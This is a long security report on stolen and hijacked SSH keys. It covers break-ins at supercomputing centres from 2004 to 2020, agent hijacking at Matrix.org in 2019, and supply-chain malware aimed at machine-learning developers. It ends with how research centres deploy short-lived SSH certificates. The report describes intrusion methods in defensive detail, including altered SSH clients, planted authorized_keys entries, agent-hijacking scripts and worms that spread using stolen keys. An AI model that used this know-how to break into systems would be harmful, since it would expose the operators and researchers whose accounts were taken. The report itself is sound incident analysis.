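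The only way to find out how many researchers protect the keys on their laptops is to ask them or have them run a script like the one from 2006. Both methods depend on volunteers, and people who suspect that their key has no passphrase may be the least willing to take part.

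## Incident reports: supercomputing centres in 2004 and 2020

Two waves of break-ins at supercomputing centres show how intruders have used researchers' accounts. In 2004 an intruder moved between American and European centres, mostly with stolen passwords, and planted SSH keys so they could return. In May 2020 more than a dozen European machines went offline after intruders moved between centres with stolen SSH credentials. The 2004 break-ins are better documented because an investigator at one of the centres published a frank account of them. The sources for 2020 are mostly short notices, one set of slides and a good deal of guesswork in the press.

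### Stanford and San Diego in 2004

Stanford University's ITSS published the advisory *Multiple UNIX compromises on campus* on 10 April 2004, while the intrusions were still going on. According to the advisory, they began with an ordinary user's account, usually because the intruder had captured the password somewhere else. If the machine lacked recent updates, the intruder used a published flaw to become root. They could then replace the SSH programs with altered versions that recorded user names, passwords, private keys and passphrases. When a researcher logged in to another centre from that machine, the intruder captured the credentials needed to log in there too. The intruder also added their own key to `authorized_keys`.

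On machines with current updates, the intruder used the stolen account to run a password-guessing program instead. This slowed some machines so much that users complained, which is how Stanford discovered several of the intrusions. Other users noticed that the "last login" message showed a time when they had not logged in.

*Tempting Fate*, a frank account by Singer, an investigator at SDSC in San Diego, describes an automatic e-mail in late March 2004 about a failed attempt to gain administrator rights in a colleague's name. The colleague knew nothing about it. The logs showed a user logging in from a collaborating site and then, within a minute, from a home cable connection in the Pacific Northwest, followed immediately by logins to every other SDSC machine where that user had an account. Singer phoned the collaborating site, which confirmed a few hours later that it had an intruder too.

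SDSC had installed the update for the flaw that the intruder probably used, but nobody had restarted the machine, so the update had not taken effect. Staff reinstalled the machine, checked all users' key files and changed the one password they knew had been stolen. A couple of days later they found more altered authorized_keys files and a second compromised machine, which had also been updated but not restarted. The intruder eventually gained root on eight of several hundred machines. The day after a newspaper quoted an SDSC spokesman as saying that the centre's infrastructure was safe, the intruder broke into a supercomputer's login node, sent the quotation to everyone logged in and shut the node down.

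The intruder planted some of the keys without root access. Weeks later, SDSC discovered that a misconfigured file server let an ordinary user read and change the files of any other user except root. The intruder had used this to add keys to authorized_keys files and to copy Singer's mailbox, which turned up at another university. Singer had replaced all his credentials because he assumed that someone had stolen his password, but the intruder didn't need them. Before SDSC could correct the setting, the intruder deleted a couple of home directories, and the centre disconnected itself from the internet until it had fixed the server.

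The centre's public statement gives a very different impression. SDSC (2004) announced on 8 April that the intruder had entered several systems over four days and that staff had quickly detected the activity each time, with no major interruptions. The statement may have been accurate as far as anyone knew that day, but the difference is a reason to be careful with the 2020 notices, most of which centres also wrote during an investigation.

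### Why new passwords failed in Linköping

SDSC changed the passwords of several thousand users, but the intruder kept logging in to compromised accounts. Singer does not explain how. The intruder could have used planted keys or captured passwords a second time, the latter of which happened at Sweden's National Supercomputer Centre (NSC) in Linköping.

On 16 June 2004, Nixon (2004) told NSC's users in *Security breach* that an intruder had stolen passwords from people who logged in from compromised computers at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg. NSC disabled every account and sent out new passwords on paper. The intruder returned on 22 June, apparently through an account whose new password they had also stolen, according to Nixon (2004) in *Yet another intrusion*. NSC then disconnected from all other networks while staff examined every machine.

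A week later, Nixon (2004) explained in *System status* that the attackers had altered SSH clients at several academic sites. The new passwords had been safe in the post, but any user who typed one into an altered client gave it to the intruder. NSC had to post new passwords to all users of one machine a second time. An SSH key would have helped only if the researcher used it from a clean machine, since Stanford had found altered clients that captured both private keys and their passphrases.

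### How large the 2004 wave was

The intruder also reached TeraGrid, a network that linked supercomputing sites across the United States. According to a news story reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, some researchers could not use TeraGrid for up to five days, and the affected sites included Argonne National Laboratory and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois.

NCSA's staff traced the connections by hand through several American sites, then through France and Croatia, to a 16-year-old in Sweden. According to McLaughlin, the decisive evidence came from pictures of his screen, which the boy had posted online because his girlfriend had designed the desktop patterns. Open windows in the pictures showed him using a machine he had no right to use.

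Estimates of how many sites were compromised differ widely. InternetNews' *Stanford’s Linux Supercomputers Compromised* repeated a press estimate of up to 20 institutions in the spring of 2004. Nixon (2013), in *Our Current Threat Environment*, put the figure at more than 1,000 sites over 18 months, including companies and military systems. The Swedish court convicted the teenager of six intrusions. The larger number is plausible for somebody who collected credentials at every site, but it is an investigator's figure, with no published list of sites to support it. The intrusions prompted the 2006 survey of known_hosts files by Schechter and colleagues.

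### The same method in 2011

In the summer of 2011, staff at the University of Oslo found an altered SSH server program on Titan, their research cluster. Nixon, who helped investigate, found that the intruder had controlled two login nodes and the cluster's master node and had been recording passwords since 23 June. Investigators traced the intrusion to the account of a user from a European astrophysics facility, where many machines were also compromised. They eventually found three or four large astrophysics sites similarly compromised. The intrusion had spread among scientists who shared telescopes and data.

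Nixon's best guess was that the intruder became root on Titan through a known but unpatched flaw. He considered this typical. In his experience, 90% of incidents in the research-computing community came from stolen or weak SSH credentials, and intruders almost always became root through flaws with an available patch or with a stolen root password. The 90% figure comes from a slide in a talk, without the number of incidents behind it. It also includes weak passwords, so it doesn't measure how often intruders steal keys.

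### What the centres confirmed in May 2020

ARCHER, the United Kingdom's national supercomputer in Edinburgh, went offline on 11 May 2020. Simpson, Whiting and colleagues (2020) write in *ARCHER and ARCHER2 SP Quarterly Report* that its manufacturer, Cray/HPE, found traces of an exploit that another site had warned it about. In a statement quoted in Paul's *Supercomputers Across Europe Targeted in Crypto-mining Attack*, the university confirmed that intruders had misused a small number of user accounts.

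Other centres closed within days. TechRadar's *Hackers turn supercomputers into cryptocurrency mining rigs* lists five clusters in Baden-Württemberg, three systems at Jülich, the Taurus machine in Dresden and a cluster at the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre (LRZ) near Munich. Switzerland's national supercomputing centre, CSCS (2020), confirmed illegal access on 16 May and closed all outside connections. It reopened on 27 May. The machine described in the University of Duisburg-Essen's *IT security* leaflet did not return until September, and then only with restrictions.

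LRZ gave the clearest explanation of how the intruders got in. According to its statement of 21 May, quoted by the security news site Duo, they had taken over user accounts on machines outside LRZ whose private SSH keys had an empty passphrase, and a software flaw then let them gain administrator rights after an ordinary login.

LRZ could not have learned this from the logins, so somebody must have examined the key files on the outside machines. Those machines were probably other clusters, in which case the intruders were collecting private keys that researchers had left in their home directories. In LRZ's *Supercomputers offline across Europe* (2020), the centre's director, Dieter Kranzlmüller, described much the same movement, from local computers to the supercomputer and then from centre to centre. He dated the first intrusions to the beginning of the year, months before the centres closed.

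The security team of EGI, a federation of European research-computing centres, published an advisory on two incidents in which an attacker was "hopping from one victim to another using compromised SSH credentials", as quoted in The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020). The attackers logged in from networks at a university in Kraków, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and at the China Science and Technology Network. These addresses are weak evidence of where an attacker lives, because someone who hops between victims always appears to connect from the last one. Kranzlmüller said there was no evidence for the theory that China was responsible.

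### What centres did about their users' keys

ARCHER and LRZ both cancelled all users' passwords and SSH keys. ARCHER's staff also changed administrator credentials, restored local file systems to their state before the break-in and scanned the other file systems. ARCHER came back on 21 May and now required users to log in with both a key and a password. Self-service requests to the service desk rose from 226 in April to 2,476 in May and were still at 1,633 in June, mainly because every user had to set a new password and upload a new key.

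Some centres acted without finding an intruder. Isambard, a regional supercomputer in south-west England, went offline although its staff saw no evidence of unauthorised access. Part of it returned with scrambled passwords and compulsory new keys, according to HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020). VSC, the shared supercomputing service in Flanders, announced in *Security measures 20 May 2020* (2020) that it would revoke every public key uploaded before that date.

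GWDG, the computing centre in Göttingen, had found no traces of an attack and stayed open. In its *Information*, it asked users to delete authorized_keys entries they no longer needed and to remove any key whose private half had ever been stored anywhere except on their personal device. This advice addressed the weakness LRZ described, but it depended on hundreds of people remembering where they had once copied a file, whereas revoking all keys worked even for users who had forgotten.

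### What outsiders inferred

Security firms and journalists drew their own conclusions about what the centres left unexplained. Some rest on good evidence and others on almost none, and press reports often did not distinguish between them.

There is fairly good evidence that many of the attacks were connected. Cado Security's *Recent Attacks Against Supercomputers* (2020) noted that researchers in several places had found the same two tools, one that let the intruder regain root access and one that removed traces from log files. EGI had described these tools in the second of its two incidents. British centres circulated hashes of such tools on 13 May, and one of the hashes Davenport reproduced also appears in Cado Security's list. Identical hashes mean identical files, which is much stronger evidence than a shared file name.

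TechRadar, citing analysis by Cado Security's co-founder, reported that the attacker had used CVE-2019-15666, a flaw in the Linux kernel. Cado Security's own article mentions that flaw only in a quotation from an anonymous commenter on the website Slashdot, who said he worked at a British centre and that the attackers were "possibly" using it. No centre confirmed this. Davenport thinks the attacker used a zero-day, a flaw with no patch available at the time, whereas CVE-2019-15666 had been in the public catalogue since 2019.

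Most reports also said that the attackers wanted to mine Monero, a cryptocurrency. EGI found mining software, and in one case the attackers had set it to run only at night, according to The Cyber Post. But the University of Edinburgh said that mining had nothing to do with the ARCHER incident, and The Block amended its article accordingly. Kranzlmüller called mining an unproven hypothesis and said that LRZ would have noticed a sudden rise in power consumption. Davenport and some of his colleagues also doubted that mining was the motive and suspected that it might be camouflage.

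Their doubt is reasonable for the British sites. The mining server that Cado Security examined belonged to EGI's first incident, while the tools circulating in Britain matched the second. Both incidents involved logins from the same compromised machine in Kraków, which connects them but doesn't prove that the same people were behind both or had the same motive. Cado Security still considered money a likelier motive than espionage. Nobody has published evidence of a different motive, and LRZ reported no sign that the intruders had read or changed users' data.

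### Eleven days at Bath

Davenport, a mathematician, led the response at Bath, which ran the Balena cluster. A forwarded e-mail about the trouble at ARCHER arrived at 23:23 on Monday 11 May 2020, with what Davenport calls a weak subject line. By Tuesday afternoon the team had found an account with onward access to Balena. The administrator saw no sign of a root compromise but wanted to block outgoing connections so that an intruder couldn't use Balena to reach other centres. Davenport agreed within minutes.

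The next day, Davenport learned that mail filters had classified all the team's messages about the incident as spam. That afternoon the administrator concluded that the intruder had compromised Balena after all, and at 15:27 the team told users it was offline, 40 hours after the first warning. That evening the Isambard team suggested disabling all SSH keys, but Bath chose to reset passwords, and the message that the deputy director approved did not mention keys.

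These two measures protect against different things:

| | Disabling all SSH keys | Resetting passwords |
|---|---|---|
| Private key copied at another centre | Stops it working on Balena | No effect |
| Key planted by the intruder on Balena | Stops it working, unless the intruder can add another | No effect |
| Password recorded on Balena | No effect | Stops it working everywhere the university accepts it |
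| Intruder who still has root | No effect | No effect |
| Accounts at other centres | No effect | No effect, unless the user reused the password there |

An intruder with root access to Bath's Balena cluster could have recorded passwords as people typed them. The team found no evidence of this but could not rule it out. Bath had good reason to worry, because the Balena password was also the user's main university password, which opened e-mail and the teaching system, and the university's first online examinations were due to start the following Monday.

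The reset did not close the route the intruder had probably used. By 19 May, Davenport was telling the university's management that the intruder had come in through other centres where Bath's users also had accounts. Anyone who had copied a private key there could presumably still use it on Balena once the machine was back. Disabling all keys would have forced up to 400 people to create and register new ones during the pandemic. For this to work properly, the server would also have had to refuse the old keys, since some users would otherwise have uploaded the same public key again.

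On 20 May the team still did not know which flaw had given the intruder root. A newer version of the operating system might not have fixed it, and their attempt to install that version had run into file system problems, so they decided to update the existing version instead. Balena returned to service on the afternoon of 22 May. Davenport could not be confident that the flaw was closed, and six years later he said that people without access to classified information still did not know what it was. If it was still open, the intruder could have used a stolen key to get in and gain root again.

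Davenport also criticises how warnings were passed on. Word reached ARCHER from Jülich through Cray's German office and then its British one. The regional centres then kept much of what they knew to themselves, so universities without a connection to one were worse off than Bath. The intruders moved between centres through shared users, but the centres had no equally good way to warn each other.

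### Kobalos

While the centres were recovering, some research clusters were infected with other malware, called Kobalos. The security company ESET (2021) found it on large computing clusters and elsewhere, including at an Asian internet provider. CERN's security team and other organisations told ESET that Kobalos was in use before the 2020 incidents. Its techniques differed from those used in the incidents, and nobody could connect it to cryptocurrency mining.

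Kobalos was usually embedded in the SSH server program and opened a backdoor when a connection arrived from a specific source port. This made some infected servers detectable remotely, so ESET scanned the internet for them and warned their owners. The intruders had also replaced the SSH client on most infected machines with one that stole usernames and passwords. ESET thinks they used these credentials to spread, the same method Stanford had described 17 years earlier. ESET recommends two-factor authentication, which would make a stolen password much less useful. It could not determine what the operators wanted.

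### The two waves compared

| Step | 2004 | May 2020 | What SSH keys explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering a centre | Captured or guessed passwords | Stolen SSH credentials, at LRZ unencrypted private keys | Little in 2004, the entry at LRZ in 2020 |
| Becoming root | Published flaws on machines without working updates | A flaw that nobody has publicly identified | Nothing |
| Collecting credentials | Altered SSH programs and password guessing | Probably copying key files | Part of it |
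| Returning | Keys planted in authorized_keys, and newly stolen passwords | Not clear from public accounts | Part of it in 2004 |
| Reaching the next centre | Users with accounts at both | Users with accounts at both | How the intruder could log in there |

The most obvious factor common to both waves is that the centres shared users. A centre could secure its own machines properly and still admit an intruder who held a real user's credentials. Singer writes that a firewall would not have helped SDSC, because SDSC had to let its users in and the intruder connected the same way they did, often from the same machines.

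The root flaw made each break-in far worse by exposing all the other users, though it did not let anyone into a centre from outside. Better maintenance would probably have prevented much of this exposure in 2004, and SDSC afterwards shortened its update cycle and gave restarts priority over keeping machines running. If Davenport is right about the zero-day, prompt updates would not have been enough in 2020, but having fewer unencrypted keys on shared machines would still have reduced the number of systems the intruders could reach.

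Stanford's 2004 advisory recommended SSH keys as one way to make accounts harder to steal, which was sensible when intruders were mainly capturing passwords. It also warned that keys would not protect people who used them from a compromised machine. By 2020 many researchers had keys, and at least some had left them unencrypted where an intruder could copy them. An intruder who did so no longer had to wait for anyone to type a password.

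Attackers may have hijacked agents in either wave, but Stanford ITSS, Singer and Davenport do not mention it. A login through a hijacked agent looks ordinary, so investigators who found one would probably have concluded that someone had stolen the key.

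## Incident reports: hijacked agents and keys stolen from machine-learning developers

The best-documented case of agent hijacking is the 2019 intrusion at the messaging project Matrix.org. More recently, attackers have put malware into software packages that machine-learning developers install, and much of it copies SSH keys. Investigators have described these thefts in detail, but little is public about what the thieves did with the keys.

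### Matrix.org, March and April 2019

Matrix.org runs a free public server for Matrix, an open protocol for encrypted chat. In 2019 the service and its supporting systems ran on about 30 machines. The developers had set these up in a hurry in August 2017, when they had to leave their previous data centre at short notice. They kept the default SSH settings, which allowed agent forwarding and direct logins as root, and they left SSH open to the internet. When the project hired an operations specialist in 2018, it prioritised new infrastructure for customers and largely ignored the old machines.

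On 13 March 2019 an intruder got in through a known flaw in Jenkins, a program that builds and tests software automatically. The team had put Jenkins on the public internet so that outside contributors could see test results, and had missed the security advisory. From there the intruder reached an old Mac Pro used to test mobile apps, added their own SSH key to it, and left a script that waited for someone to log in to the build account. If that person forwarded an SSH agent, the script would use it to add the intruder's key to the root account on as many other machines as possible.

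At 12:32 GMT on 4 April, a team member logged in to the Mac for maintenance and forwarded an agent to reach other machines from there. The script planted most of the intruder's keys during that login. The next day the intruder hijacked a second developer's agent on a production server and gained access to two more hosts.

Logging out promptly would have given little protection because the hijacking was automatic. A script can plant a key on many machines within seconds, whether or not the intruder is watching.

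On 9 April a security researcher warned the team that its Jenkins was out of date. While updating it the next day, the team found an unfamiliar key in root's account on the build server, and then found the same key on other hosts, 19 in total. The intruder had put it in `authorized_keys2`, an old second file that OpenSSH still reads by default and administrators easily overlook. The team could tell the key was foreign because it kept a database of its members' keys, which few research clusters do for their users.

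Between 4 and 6 April the intruder had mainly searched for more credentials. They copied the team's encrypted password database, obtained hashes of users' passwords and installed other backdoors. Most accounts on most servers held a copy of the configuration files, which contained unencrypted secrets. The team found no sign that the intruder had changed its source code or released software, although the signing keys for some releases were on compromised machines.

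The team locked the intruder out on 11 April and rebuilt the service from scratch. Early the next morning, the intruder redirected the project's website to a page of their own, using a stolen access key for Cloudflare, which managed the site's address. The team thought it had replaced that key, but it had replaced a staff member's personal key instead because of a confusing menu. Nobody had checked that the stolen key no longer worked.

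### Why forwarding only to trusted servers failed

GitHub's guide at the time told users to forward their agent only to servers they trusted. Several people on the Matrix.org team had therefore turned on forwarding for every machine in the project's domain, because these were their own servers and seemed the safest choice.

Administrators can run a server without knowing that an intruder is on it. The team took four weeks to discover that the build server was compromised, and during that time its members had no reason to treat it differently from any other machine. Their keys also gave root access to much of the network, so a login to an old test machine exposed the production servers. A researcher deciding whether to trust a cluster's login node has even less information, because they do not run the machine and cannot inspect it.

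The team then changed how it used SSH, though it was still rolling out some of the changes in May 2019. The table compares these changes with the attack.

| Change | Effect on the same attack | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Servers refuse agent forwarding, and staff use ProxyJump | The script finds no agent to use | An intruder with root on a server can switch forwarding back on there, so staff must also stop requesting it |
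| No root logins over SSH | A key planted in root's account does not work | The intruder can plant a key in another account |
| Central management of keys in a directory that only root can edit | An ordinary account cannot add keys, and an unexpected one is easier to spot | An intruder with root can still add a key |
| Separate keys for each device and level of access | A hijacked agent opens fewer machines | Administrators still need keys for the important ones |
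| Second factor for SSH | Signatures from the agent are not enough to log in | Sessions that are already open remain usable |
| Access only through a VPN and jump hosts | A planted key does not work directly from the internet | An intruder already inside the network may still reach other machines |

The team recommended deploy keys for fetching private code from a server. It had begun to issue separate keys before the attack. These keys did not prevent the attack, but they helped investigators work out what had happened.

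MITRE's ATT&CK entry on SSH hijacking leaves out the Matrix.org intrusion, so its single example is poor evidence that hijacking is rare.

### A malicious PyTorch dependency, December 2022

PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, offers nightly builds with the latest changes as well as stable releases. PyTorch (2022) warned that anyone who had installed a nightly build on Linux with the standard installer, pip, between 25 and 30 December 2022 had also installed a malicious package. Users of the stable releases were not affected.

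PyTorch's nightly builds needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept on its own server. Somebody uploaded a different package with the same name to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public collection of Python software, and pip installed that one instead. The malicious program inside it ran only when a user's code imported triton. PyTorch does not do this by default, so some people who installed the package will never have run the program.

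When it did run, it uploaded up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory and everything in the .ssh directory, skipping files of about 100 kilobytes or more. Private keys are much smaller than that, so the upload could include both the keys and the list of servers in known_hosts.

According to Wiz (2022), the package's creator said they had meant no harm and had deleted the data. No SSH key from this theft is publicly known to have been used. But users could not verify the deletion, so those who had run the package still needed to replace their keys.

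### LiteLLM, March and October 2026

LiteLLM is a tool that lets programs use language models from many providers through one interface. On 24 March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used in its release process. Attackers had compromised Trivy and apparently used it to steal LiteLLM's publishing credentials.

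Willison (2026) explains in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that installing litellm 1.82.8 was enough to trigger the malware, while version 1.82.7 required a program to import the affected part. The malware collected the whole .ssh directory, along with cloud credentials, cryptocurrency wallets and command histories.

The published figures for this attack differ:

| Source | Time available | Downloads |
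|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM's notice | About 40 minutes | Not given |
| Daniel Hnyk's analysis of PyPI data | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| PyPI's own report | 2 hours 32 minutes | More than 119,000 |

The two download totals differ mainly because they cover different lengths of time. Hnyk's count, cited in Willison's *LiteLLM Hack* (2026), works out at about 1,020 downloads a minute, and the figures in PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) at about 780. PyPI's longer window is safer to use because PyPI ran the service and imposed the quarantine. LiteLLM told people to check any installation made between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC that day.

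Download counts include installations by automated systems, so they don't show how many people installed a package. PyPI estimated that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations requested the newest version instead of a fixed one. LiteLLM's official container image used fixed versions and was unaffected.

LiteLLM told affected users to replace their SSH keys and all other secrets on the machine. Neither LiteLLM nor PyPI reported that anyone had logged in with a stolen SSH key.

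The nearest thing to such a report is Eriksen's *CanisterWorm Gets Teeth*, which covers other malware from TeamPCP, the group behind the March attack. It describes a variant of CanisterWorm that spreads over SSH. The variant takes private keys from an infected machine, finds user names and addresses in that machine's login records, and tries the keys at those addresses. It installs a backdoor on most machines it reaches, but wipes those set up for Iran. A passphrase on the key file would usually stop this kind of automatic spread. Eriksen analysed the code and named no victims, so the report shows what the attackers intended but not how often it worked.

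In October attackers compromised LiteLLM again. The malicious version 1.107.0 was on PyPI for about an hour and three quarters on 21 October, and in container registries for nearly an hour longer. It ran whenever any Python program started and again collected SSH keys, among other data (Singh, 2026, *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*). A background program repeated the theft every hour and could download new code. If that program was still running, removing the package's visible files and replacing the keys would not stop the theft.

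The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM release. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach through the release.

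Thieves may prefer cloud credentials to SSH keys because they are easier to turn into money. A cloud credential works at a well-known address and can give immediate access to expensive computing. A thief with an SSH key must find a server that accepts it, then work out what the account can be used for.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the October attack to the master key for an internal tool, which a staff member published by mistake on 27 May. The team quickly removed the file and noted that it had to revoke the key, but never did. On 10 October, an intruder used the key to obtain an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. This wasn't an SSH key, but deleting a leaked SSH key from a repository without revoking it would be the same mistake.

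### Shai-Hulud and staff devices at AI companies

Shai-Hulud is a worm that first spread in September 2025 through npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. It steals developers' credentials and infects more packages using any credentials that allow it to publish software. MITRE's *TeamPCP* (2026) attributes a 2026 version called Mini Shai-Hulud to TeamPCP and lists private keys among the things the worm steals. The group later released the worm's code, so others may have made some of the newer variants.

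On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a set of tools for building websites, in six minutes (InfoQ, *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages*, 2026). The malware stole SSH keys, GitHub tokens and cloud credentials. The wider attack that day affected over 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages (SafeDep, *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages*, 2026).

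The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations. Here's What That Means* (2026) reports that a Shai-Hulud variant found in August searched 469 places for credentials, compared with 189 for earlier ones.

Two AI developers disclosed that the May attack had reached staff devices. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports two compromised employee devices and unauthorised access to some of the internal code repositories those employees could use. The attackers took a limited amount of credential material from the repositories. OpenAI found no later misuse of it and no sign that the attackers had reached production systems, customer data or intellectual property.

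Those repositories also held the certificates that identify OpenAI's apps as genuine, so the company replaced the certificates and required Mac users to update. OpenAI had started rolling out a rule that blocks very new packages, but the two devices didn't have it yet. PyPI recommends the same measure with a three-day delay. That delay would have blocked both sets of malicious LiteLLM versions, which were online for only hours. It suits nightly builds less well, because people install those to get the newest code.

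The French company Mistral AI traced its case to one developer's device. The worm had published malicious versions of Mistral's software for connecting to its models. GitLab's *GHSA-jgg6-4rpr-wfh7* (2026) dates the npm versions from 22:45 UTC on 11 May to the early hours of 12 May. According to Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026), these did not work because a file was missing. The PyPI version, which was available for roughly three hours, collected credentials when a program on a Linux machine imported it.

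Mistral AI found no impact on its infrastructure. TeamPCP claimed to have copied the company's repositories and asked for $25,000. TechNadu's *TeamPCP Claims Mistral AI Breach* (2026) called the claim unverified at the time. By July, MITRE listed Mistral AI among the organisations from which the group had stolen source code. Mistral AI and MITRE may both be correct, since an intruder can steal a company's code from a developer's laptop or a hosting site without entering the company's own servers.

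Neither company mentions SSH keys or training clusters in its statement, so it is unclear whether the devices held cluster keys and, if they did, whether the company checked for logins with them. MITRE records that TeamPCP used stolen access tokens and cloud accounts, but lists no SSH logins. Its entry is incomplete, though, because it also omits the SSH spread that Eriksen found.

### CrowdSec and access after leaving

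On 22 May 2026 an attacker copied about 170 private GitHub repositories from CrowdSec, a French security company, through the account of an employee who had just left. CrowdSec had kept his GitHub access open so that he could finish some work. The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026) reports that the company blamed the TanStack attack, which it says had compromised his laptop.

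The attacker used a GitHub access token, not an SSH key, but a leftover authorized_keys entry creates the same danger. CrowdSec removed the former employee's account three days after the theft but learned of the theft only in September, after the code appeared on an online forum.

The Hacker News adds that the company had already removed his other access and thinks this is why it saw nothing suspicious in its Amazon systems. The token left no trace in the GitHub logs that CrowdSec could check, but GitHub's support staff reconstructed its history. No outside company keeps such records for SSH, so a cluster that deletes its login logs after a month would have had nothing left to search by September.

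Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, also suffered a theft linked to TanStack. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) found that the theft was confined to the company's GitHub environment. In both cases, the known damage was to code hosting, which stolen tokens can access directly.

### What is documented between the laptop and the training cluster

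Each of the early steps of the path has at least one public case, but no single case covers the whole path.

| Step | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Malware runs on an AI developer's staff device | Documented at OpenAI and Mistral AI in 2026 |
| Malware copies SSH private keys | Documented in analyses of the malware, but without a count of the keys taken |
| An intruder logs in elsewhere with a stolen SSH key | Documented in the 2020 supercomputer intrusions, but not for keys taken through these packages |
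| An intruder hijacks a forwarded agent | Documented at Matrix.org |
| An intruder plants a key in order to return | Documented at Matrix.org and at supercomputing centres in 2004 |
| An intruder uses a stolen key or hijacked agent to enter an AI company's training cluster | No known public case |
| The intruder then copies model weights or changes training code | No known public case |

The missing cases could mean that these attacks rarely succeed. A stolen key file is not enough to get into a training cluster that also requires a VPN and a second factor. Thieves who collect credentials from thousands of machines may also never examine most of the SSH keys they hold.

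But victims may also have missed such logins or kept them private, since a company has little reason to describe its training cluster in public. The Matrix.org team found its intruder only because a stranger warned it about outdated software, and the planted keys might otherwise have stayed there much longer.

Attackers can also reach machine-learning clusters without first compromising a laptop. SentinelLABS's *PCPJack* (2026) describes a worm that looks for services left open to the internet, including Ray, which distributes machine-learning work across many computers. The worm steals credentials there and tries to spread to other machines. If a cluster's Ray service is exposed, blocking public access to it is more urgent than tidying up users' SSH keys.

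## Deployment reports: certificates, central key registries and hardware-backed keys

A stolen or planted SSH key is useful to an intruder mainly because it keeps working until somebody removes it. Many research centres no longer rely on their users to remove keys. Some accept only keys from a central registry, and others issue certificates that expire within a day. Operators have published much more about how these systems work than about whether break-ins became rarer.

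### How a certificate login works

An SSH certificate is a public key signed by an authority that servers trust, valid for named accounts and a limited time. Isambard-AI, a British national supercomputer for AI research in Bristol, uses certificates for all SSH logins. Alam, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC*, describe the steps:

1. The researcher runs a small program on the laptop, which reads the public key and opens a sign-in page in the browser.
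2. The researcher signs in, usually with a university account and a second factor.
3. The centre's portal looks up the researcher's active projects and the accounts that belong to them. Each person has a separate account for each project.
4. The certificate authority signs the public key together with the account names and an expiry time. The private key stays on the laptop.
5. The researcher connects through a jump host. The login node checks the authority's signature, the account name and the expiry time, and the laptop signs the login data with the private key as in any other key login.

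The login node needs only the authority's public key, so administrators don't have to add a line there for each user. GÉANT, which connects Europe's research networks, offers a shared authority that works the same way. Each site sets its servers to accept the authority's certificates and matches each person's identifier to a local account.

Researchers usually repeat the sign-in every working day. Isambard's certificates last 12 hours, according to the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS) user guide, *Log in (SSH and Clifton)*. CINECA's *Access to the Systems* gives the same lifetime for the Italian centre. NERSC's *Multi-Factor Authentication (MFA)* gives a default of 24 hours for the US Department of Energy's computing centre in Berkeley. CSC in Finland also uses 24 hours for its Roihu system.

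The Swiss centre CSCS has stopped accepting passwords over SSH. According to CSCS's *Using SSH*, certificates last one day by default and users can create up to five a day. A user who loses a laptop can revoke its certificate on a web page, which immediately takes effect on all the centre's systems. CSCS is also phasing out the option to have its server create the key pair, because the private key then has to cross the network to reach the user.

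### When a researcher leaves

Suppose Clara, a postdoc, leaves her university on a Friday. She once added the key on her laptop to a shared account that copies datasets. The university closes her account at 17:00.

If the cluster uses ordinary authorized_keys files, she leaves a leftover entry in each account.

If the cluster uses certificates and Clara got her last one at 15:00 on Friday, it expires at 03:00 on Saturday. She can't get another, because the sign-in fails once her university no longer vouches for her. On Isambard, the project leader can also remove her from the project, and everyone's access ends when the project does. To end her access on Friday afternoon, the centre would have to revoke the certificate or close the cluster account.

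| What Clara leaves behind | authorized_keys files | Certificates only |
|---|---|---|
| Key on her laptop | Works until someone removes the entry or closes the account | Works until 03:00 on Saturday |
| Access to the shared account | Works until someone recognises her key | Ends at 03:00 too, if members must sign in personally to get it |
| An open session | Continues until someone ends it | Continues until someone ends it |
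| A key that an intruder planted in her account | Works while the account is open | Does not work if the servers ignore authorized_keys files |

To use a shared account at NERSC, a member of a collaboration signs in with their own password and one-time code and receives a temporary key for that account.

The automatic cut-off depends on who manages the person's identity. Isambard has a fallback sign-in for people whose employer is outside the academic federation, such as vendors and staff of the UK's AI Safety Institute. The centre manages those identities itself, so closing a leaver's work account does not automatically close their Isambard account. Certificates also wouldn't have helped in a case like CrowdSec's, where the company deliberately left a former employee's access open.

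### What an intruder can still do

A short lifetime partly makes up for weaker protection of the key file. *SSHProxy* (Singer, 2019) reports that NERSC's service issues unencrypted private keys. CCAT's *Client setup*, written for users of a telescope project's computers in Cologne, recommends leaving private keys unencrypted for its 16-hour certificates, because the software can then renew them without asking for a passphrase.

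A thief who copies a 24-hour key at a random moment has, on average, 12 hours left to use it. The key will have expired by the time someone sorts through thousands of stolen files weeks later, but a faster attacker may have enough time to use it. After one of the LiteLLM compromises, the attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials within four and a half hours. Malware that stays on the laptop can also copy the next day's key.

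An intruder who gets in for a few hours can copy data, change training scripts or leave a program running. A server also checks the certificate only at login, so a session opened with a 12-hour certificate can run for weeks. BriCS therefore forbids users to leave sessions running on login nodes with tools such as tmux, and its staff may end them without warning. NIST's draft rules for clusters, by contrast, suggested tmux so that people could disconnect without ending their sessions.

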